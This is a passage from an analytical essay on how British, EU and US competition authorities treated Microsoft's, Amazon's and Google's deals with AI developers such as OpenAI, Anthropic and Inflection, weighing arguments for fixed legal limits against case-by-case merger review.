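Inflection survived as a legal entity and kept its models, but it abandoned its chatbot and turned to testing and adapting models for business customers. Weeks earlier, it had launched Inflection-2.5, a competitor to GPT-4. Critics therefore call the deal an acquisition in all but legal form, and the coalition called it a "killer acquisition", a purchase that ends a rival's product. A partner at Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, described the attraction for buyers: "You get the IP and team without FTC scrutiny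 or approval."

Inflection might have failed anyway. Barnett points out that developing large models may cost more than venture capitalists will risk, so a deal with a large company can be a startup's best exit. Meyer thought that Microsoft wanted to avoid relying too much on OpenAI, in which case the deal removed one competitor but helped to create another. Even Barnett, though, calls the Inflection deal an "acquisition" and accepts that such deals have rightly raised concern. Amazon made a very similar deal with Adept in June 2024, and Google made one with the chatbot company Character.AI that August, at an estimated cost of more than $2.5 billion.

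### How a minority investor could gain control

The coalition believed that large companies made all these deals to bring start-ups "into their fold (and under their control)", a phrase the Balanced Economy Project quotes on its site. An investor would not need a majority of the shares to have this control, because it could use its position as supplier, distributor and source of future money.

The deals gave the large companies power over AI developers mainly by making each developer dependent on one cloud provider. Anthropic had named Amazon as its primary provider for "mission critical workloads" and apparently had to train future models on Amazon's chips. Because switching is costly, a contract that allows other suppliers can still be exclusive in practice. FTC staff were also concerned about switching costs but did not measure them.

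The staff also found that the partnerships gave at least one cloud provider its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue figures. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and one document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the provider's own model was competitive. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on the work. The published study omits most of the companies' names, so readers often can't tell which partnership had which terms.

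The coalition's main evidence of influence over strategy was the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft reportedly pressed the board to reverse the decision and offered jobs to Altman and every OpenAI employee. Altman soon returned, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat on a new board. Microsoft had real power, but it shared that power with OpenAI's employees. Nearly all of them had threatened to leave, and OpenAI could not ignore them because its staff was its main asset. Microsoft's job offer made their threat far more credible. Microsoft gave up the observer's seat in July 2024, which Meyer attributes to pressure from regulators.

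A less well-known contract term is better evidence, because it shows a supplier restricting how a start-up competed. The FTC staff found that at least one developer effectively had to offer models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold directly. It could not release a new model on its own service first, or offer better models there, to win customers away from the cloud provider. SOMO's count of shared suppliers could not show this kind of restriction.

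The coalition's last concern was that a deal could remove a competitor, either because the start-up stops competing, as Inflection did, or because the investor stops developing its own AI. The FTC study also supports the second possibility, since it found that executives at one cloud provider agreed it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own models today, so any such restraint did not last.

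The FTC staff listed access to computing and talent, switching costs, and sensitive information as areas to watch, but did not conclude that the deals were illegal or had harmed competition. Their confidential evidence ended in September 2024, before OpenAI renegotiated its contract.

### Barnett's case for the deals

Barnett argues that the partnerships divide labour efficiently, with Microsoft providing capital and data centres and OpenAI providing specialist researchers. OpenAI needed billions of dollars before it had a proven way to make money, so most venture capitalists could not fund it and a stock-market listing was unrealistic. Without Microsoft, it might have remained an obscure start-up. Instead, with its help, OpenAI overtook Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Barnett concludes that obstacles to such deals would leave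 AI development to the few companies rich enough to do everything themselves.

He also disputes the idea that a company gains by extending a monopoly from one layer to the next. If customers will pay at most $100 for an AI service and competing developers can supply the model for $30, a company with a monopoly on computing can already charge $70 for its part. If it took over the models as well, it could not charge more than $100 in total, so the second monopoly would add nothing to its profits. Chicago School economists used this reasoning to defend vertical integration.

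Barnett accepts, however, that a dominant company can still do harm if it denies an equally efficient competitor an essential input or a route to customers. According to the American government's case, Microsoft did this to the browser company Netscape in the 1990s by building its own browser into Windows and restricting Netscape's other distribution channels. The calculation above also covers only today's profits. A cloud company may want influence over a model developer because the developer could one day threaten its main business, a motive much closer to what Meagher's allies fear.

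Barnett argues that the AI partnerships do not fit the exception because they leave developers free to deal with others. OpenAI licensed ChatGPT to Apple and has sold products to businesses for less than Microsoft charged. Microsoft backed Mistral and Inflection as well as OpenAI, which looks like hedging by an investor unsure who will win. Barnett puts the number of AI companies Microsoft backed at about 96 in one place and 25 in another, but either figure is consistent with hedging. He adds that large companies have good reason to fund a young industry that will buy their services, and that developers can use the deals to spread their own technology and gain bargaining power.

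He doubts that the market will tip towards a single winner, since open models are free to download and many developers specialise. Microsoft can put OpenAI's models into Office, but he replies that this benefits users, that Google, Amazon and Apple can offer bundles of their own, and that antitrust law protects competition rather than particular competitors.

His most serious challenge to critics of Microsoft's investment is to name who else would have financed OpenAI as quickly. The coalition did not name anyone. Needing money does not justify every condition attached to it, though. An investor who builds a supercomputer for one customer may reasonably ask for some assurance of business, but it is harder to see why efficient financing would require a developer to withhold a better model from its own customers.

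Barnett also overstates how free OpenAI was. His article is current to the end of 2025, when Microsoft still had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud. His reply on bundling relies on competition among Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which would do little to reassure someone worried about the power of those companies.

### What happened to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic now have many more computing suppliers. OpenAI signed with Oracle in 2024, and with CoreWeave and Google in 2025. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI had deals with Amazon and Google even before it amended its agreement with Microsoft in April 2026. Anthropic also uses several suppliers but still calls Amazon its primary cloud provider, according to a statement republished by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and an investor in Anthropic.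 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The minimum payments to Amazon and Google make up less than a third of that, although some of the rest may pay for chips that Google designed.

The developers have also become strong competitors. Barnett cites figures that put ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot market at 75 per cent in December 2025, against 9.4 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot and almost 6 per cent for Gemini. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion on hand. The coalition had warned that partnerships would prevent start-ups from ever becoming a serious threat, but it was wrong about the two most important ones, OpenAI and Anthropic.

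Barnett's explanation fits this outcome better, but the outcome does not prove that the original terms were harmless. OpenAI won its first major concession in January 2025, after more than a year of official scrutiny, and Microsoft might have conceded less without that scrutiny. OpenAI had also outgrown its supplier, and by October 2024 its leaders were complaining that Microsoft could not provide servers fast enough. The record does not show how much the scrutiny and OpenAI's need for more servers each mattered.

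Both sides of these deals have bargaining power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that exclusivity was giving way to mutual dependence, with Microsoft still well placed to profit from OpenAI's success. OpenAI still pays Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, according to index.vn. Amazon and Google have combined paper gains of roughly $260 billion on Anthropic, and also earn cloud revenue and sales fees from it.

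The developers also share more investors than they did. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, index.vn reports. In late 2025, Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia committed $10 billion. Barnett would see this as hedging, and it makes each developer less dependent on a single backer. But Amazon and Microsoft now have money in both leading independent developers while selling models of their own. The coalition had asked the CMA to consider the partnerships' combined effect, which has become more important as the exclusive terms have disappeared.

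## What competition authorities decided and why Meagher wants fixed limits

Britain's CMA examined Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection and the investments that Amazon and Google made in Anthropic, and it blocked none of them. It assessed whether the deal harmed competition only in the Inflection case. It found that the other three fell outside merger law, so the coalition's main question about them remains unanswered. The British cases give some support to Meagher's preference for fixed limits, but they also show how a fixed limit can let a deal through.

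### How the British merger test works

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA must first establish that two businesses have "ceased to be distinct". Businesses can meet this test without combining if one gains material influence over the other, meaning it can affect the other's commercial strategy, for instance by vetoing proposals. The next level is de facto control, the power to decide that strategy, and the highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes. A move from one level to the next counts as a new merger.

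The deal must also be large enough. In 2024 this meant that the target had more than £70 million of turnover in Britain, or that the two businesses together accounted for at least a quarter of the supply of some product or service there. If the deal has already taken effect, the CMA has four months to send it for an in-depth investigation, starting when the deal was completed or when the CMA learned the main facts, whichever is later.

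Once a deal passes the earlier tests, the CMA asks whether it is likely to lessen competition substantially. If the deal fails one of those tests, the CMA reaches no view on its effects.

| Deal | Decision | Influence or control | Size | Effect on competition | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes | Large enough | No realistic prospect of substantial harm | Effect on competition |
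| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left open | Too small | Not considered | Size |
| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover too small; share of supply left open | Not considered | Influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Influence since 2019, but no move to control | Left open | Not considered | Influence |

### Inflection: a merger, but of a weak competitor

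In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA decided that it could review a hiring-and-licensing deal even though the start-up survived as a legal entity. Critics had expected such deals to escape review for that reason. The CMA held that a business consists of activities, and that a team with the relevant know-how may by itself be enough to count as one. Microsoft had hired nearly all of Inflection's team and licensed its technology, so the former Inflection staff could continue their old product plans at Microsoft.

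Microsoft's deal with Inflection seems to have been large enough for the CMA to review only because of ChatGPT. The CMA counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product, since Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, and found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than a quarter of British visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. By counting OpenAI's product when it assessed the Inflection deal, the CMA partly met the coalition's request to look at the partnerships together.

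The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection put little pressure on its competitors. Its chatbot, Pi, was about as capable as many others, but few people used it, and Inflection had failed to sustain or greatly increase its user numbers. Competitors didn't see Pi's speciality, emotional intelligence, as a threat, and could copy its features if users came to value them. None of the potential business customers that had looked at Inflection's model named a feature that made it more attractive than established competitors' models.

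This is the only one of the four decisions on whether a deal harmed competition, and it counts against the coalition's description of a "killer acquisition", at least if that means the removal of a serious rival. The CMA looked only at the loss of a direct competitor in chatbots and foundation models, and did not assess the coalition's other worry, that Inflection's staff would strengthen Microsoft in office software and cloud computing. Inflection was also just two years old, so its prospects were hard to judge.

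### OpenAI: too late to review the influence

The OpenAI case took much longer. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the authority invited comments on 8 December 2023, formally opened its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced the result the next day. It explained its reasons in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, as Microsoft acknowledged. The CMA did not investigate then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and the time limit for investigating that change had since expired. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note in February 2023, after investing another $10 billion, but the CMA again decided not to investigate because the level of influence had probably not changed.

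The partnership could therefore qualify only if Microsoft had moved from influence to control. The CMA thought it might have, because of Microsoft's part in Sam Altman's return to OpenAI. It eventually concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. It relied particularly on the changes of January 2025, which had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute. Its conclusion applies to the looser partnership that existed when it made the decision.

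OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control. In a later submission, it described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential sources of influence. The CMA removed the details from the published decision at the companies' request, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the examples were. Such evidence from the dependent company bears on control much more directly than market share does.

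The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported that Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, repeated this warning publicly. One concern was that Microsoft could restrict other cloud providers' and software companies' access to OpenAI's models. The CMA never decided whether this was likely. In January 2025, in a separate study of the cloud market, it had provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had strong positions in the specialised computing that AI requires.

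### Anthropic: two similar investments, two different reasons

In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Amazon's investment did not meet the size test, because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not reach a quarter of supply on any measure it tried. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, which Amazon denied. Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider and had a right to advise its management on significant business issues. The CMA held that supply agreements and rights of this kind could, in some circumstances, contribute to material influence.

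The CMA did decide whether Google had material influence over Anthropic. Its *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found none, partly because Google had no votes and no board seat. Other investors had the same or similar rights to be consulted, and Anthropic had spread its computing, sales channels and funding across several companies. The many internal documents the CMA read showed frequent contact between the companies, mostly on technical matters, but no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its strategy.

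This is the best official evidence that a start-up can take a large company's money without coming under its control. It does not extend to Amazon, on which Anthropic relied more heavily. Both decisions also came before most of the money was invested. Google's investment has grown more than tenfold since then, and Anthropic is now so large that a comparable deal would almost certainly meet the size test.

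### The European Union and the United States

In 2024 the European Commission also decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside its merger rules, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*. The Commission dropped its review of the Inflection deal that September, just after the European Court of Justice ruled that national authorities could not refer deals to the Commission if they had no power to review those deals themselves.

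The European Commission has since turned to cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services businesses need to reach their customers. In 2025 the Commission announced that it would consider whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds qualified (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that they did (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). On 2 October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to designate both services in November. The decision was still a draft at that point, and it remains unconfirmed whether the Commission has adopted it.

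Designation would require Amazon and Microsoft to make their cloud services work with competitors' products and would limit how they lock customers in, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*. An AI developer could then leave either company more easily, which would weaken the dependence that Meagher's allies describe. But designation would not undo any investment, and the Commission's plan does not cover Google's cloud or Nvidia's chips.

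US officials have studied the deals more than they have ruled on them. In January 2024 an FTC official warned that inaction could be especially harmful in AI, because market power can distort the path of innovation. A year later, the agency's staff issued a study of the deals without giving a verdict on them. According to Bologa, American regulators are still investigating parts of the industry.

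### Meagher's case for bright-line rules

Meagher told Schöpflin Stiftung that open-ended investigations, whether into competition, efficiency, concentration or even power, will "inevitably fail to challenge monopolies". Large companies influence politics, lawmaking and ideas, and she considers this ability to subvert regulation part of monopoly power. She therefore argues that any remedy must reduce the corporation's ability to accumulate capital and be as hard as possible to manipulate. She proposes bright-line rules such as size limits, structural limits and outright bans, which apply without a study of each case.

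Her ProMarket article has the same theme, and ProMarket's summary of it lists "bigness" and per se rules among the ideas that the neo-Brandeisian movement must keep defending. A per se rule makes conduct illegal without requiring proof of harm, as American law does with price-fixing between competitors.

Meagher does not apply these ideas to AI in the interview, and she gives no figures. A size limit could cap the share of the world's AI computing power that one company may own. A structural limit could bar a large cloud provider from developing foundation models, and a ban could stop it from buying stakes in companies that develop them. Such a ban would have prevented the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic without authorities having to measure influence.

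The OpenAI case supports Meagher's argument for fixed limits. The CMA wrote that there is no "bright line" between material influence and control, so it had to study the whole relationship. It did this for 15 months, while the companies changed the terms. An authority that works this way also depends on what companies disclose. The CMA learned in April 2024, through the Amazon case, that Google had a right to advise Anthropic's management, although the first version of the letter granting Google's rights dated from October 2022.

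The CMA was also under political pressure. The British government had called on regulators to help stimulate economic growth, and in January 2025 it made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, interim chair of the CMA. The campaign group Foxglove, one of the coalition's members, said the OpenAI decision showed the authority had been "defanged". Meagher has this sort of influence in mind, but the timing does not prove that it affected the decision. The CMA's stated reason, that OpenAI had gained other suppliers, was true.

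Her case is weaker where the law already contains fixed limits. The £70 million turnover threshold kept Amazon's investment in Anthropic from being reviewed before the CMA had decided whether Amazon had influence. The DMA's thresholds had a similar effect. The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) notes that the law relies on numerical thresholds, such as turnover and user counts, and that neither AWS nor Azure meets them. Its usual test requires 45 million monthly users in the EU, which suits a social network much better than a service sold to businesses. The Commission could apply the law to the two largest clouds only through the kind of open-ended investigation that Meagher expects to fail.

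The Inflection deal is another difficulty for fixed limits, because a ban on buying shares would not have covered it. Microsoft hired Inflection's staff and licensed its technology instead. The CMA could review the deal because its test is flexible and looks at substance rather than legal form. Lawyers can plan around a precise rule more easily than around a vague one, so a precise rule is not always harder to manipulate.

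Meagher could reply that these thresholds determine only when an authority may act, whereas her limits would apply to the company itself. A cap on Microsoft's total size would apply equally however it structured its deals. This deals well with evasion, but companies would then lobby over the level of the cap and what counts towards it, and Meagher accepts that they can subvert any constraint. Voters could at least follow a dispute over one number in a legislature more easily than disputes over the facts of every case.

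### What the coalition asked for

The Balanced Economy Project supported a different approach in a joint submission of May 2024, published by ARTICLE 19. The signatories asked the CMA to investigate the deals with Inflection, Mistral and Anthropic under the existing test and to unwind any that reduced competition. They expected that authorities would soon have to go further, with rules on equal access, compulsory licences and, if necessary, "full corporate quarantines" to keep a company out of a market.

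Their example of equal access was BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, negotiated the separation of BT's network business, Openreach, from its retail business without a full break-up. Openreach had to supply competitors on the same terms as the rest of BT, and a special unit at Ofcom monitors the arrangement. The same rule would require Google to offer Anthropic chips on the terms that Google's own AI laboratory gets. It would address dependence while leaving Google free to invest. It would also need constant supervision, because Google could favour its laboratory through delivery dates or technical support as well as prices.

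The coalition's main precedent is a 1956 consent decree, a court-approved agreement between the US Justice Department and the telephone company AT&T. AT&T had 598,000 employees and a monopoly on the telephone network and the equipment used in it. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had developed the transistor, but AT&T was slow to manufacture it in quantity. The Justice Department had sued to break the company up but settled for the decree, which required AT&T to stay out of computing and license more than 7,000 patents without charge. The submission cites a study by Watzinger and colleagues, who found that patenting in the affected fields rose by 25 per cent relative to similar fields over the next five years. Small and new companies outside telecommunications drove the increase.

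The result supports the coalition's claim that strong remedies need not harm innovation. But the gains came mostly in other industries. Free patents did little to displace AT&T in its own industry, where it kept its monopoly until 1984. In AI, many capable models are already free to download, and the scarce resource is data centres, which competitors cannot copy under a free licence as they can a patented design. BT is therefore a better model for cloud computing than AT&T is.

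Both precedents count against Meagher's view of investigations. The decree that kept AT&T out of computing was the kind of structural limit she favours, yet it resulted from a lawsuit against one company. Ofcom also used its ordinary competition powers to reach its settlement with BT. Meagher could answer that AT&T's telephone monopoly lasted nearly three decades after the decree, but an approach that has produced such remedies does not inevitably fail.

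### Objections to intervening

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argued that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a merger. ITIF's *Comments to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority* pointed out that the two companies had separate management, that Microsoft had no voting seat on OpenAI's board, and that the board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. These facts are good evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but British law requires only material influence, which Microsoft admitted having. ITIF was right about the outcome, but the CMA did not accept its reasoning, and the argument would have failed if the CMA had acted in 2019.

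ITIF also denied that the partnership harmed competition, arguing that Microsoft had no comparable model of its own to withdraw, that other developers could buy access to OpenAI's models, and that Microsoft's cloud offered competing models such as Meta's Llama 2. This answers the charge that two direct competitors had joined forces in 2019. It is a weaker answer to the CMA's concern about access, because those developers were buying a service that OpenAI could run only on Microsoft's cloud, and the terms Microsoft might set for its competitors mattered more than whether it supplied them.

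ITIF also warned more broadly that intervention would discourage partnerships throughout the technology industry. It credited Microsoft's money and computing power with making OpenAI's models possible, much as Barnett does, and urged Britain to leave two American companies to American regulators. The CMA agreed that partnerships can bring significant benefits, including faster access to scarce inputs. ITIF's objection is strongest against an outright ban on investment, which would have stopped Microsoft in 2019. A ban on exclusive supply or on withholding better models from other channels would discourage investment much less, since the investor could still profit from its shares. Such a rule would be just as fixed as a size limit, but it would do little to achieve Meagher's main aim of reducing the size of the largest companies.

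Early intervention can also misjudge a changing market. If the CMA had unwound the deals because of the coalition's mistaken forecast about OpenAI and Anthropic, it might have cut off the computing power that made their growth possible. But the CMA left the 2019 investment alone because the industry was young, and by the time the industry had matured, the CMA no longer had the power to review that investment.

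A longer time limit would close this gap without capping any company's size. Parliament could let the CMA return to an early investment once the start-up became important, when the authority could judge facts instead of forecasts. Investors would dislike not knowing for years whether a deal was safe, and some might stay away. With a fixed rule, they would at least know in advance what they may buy.
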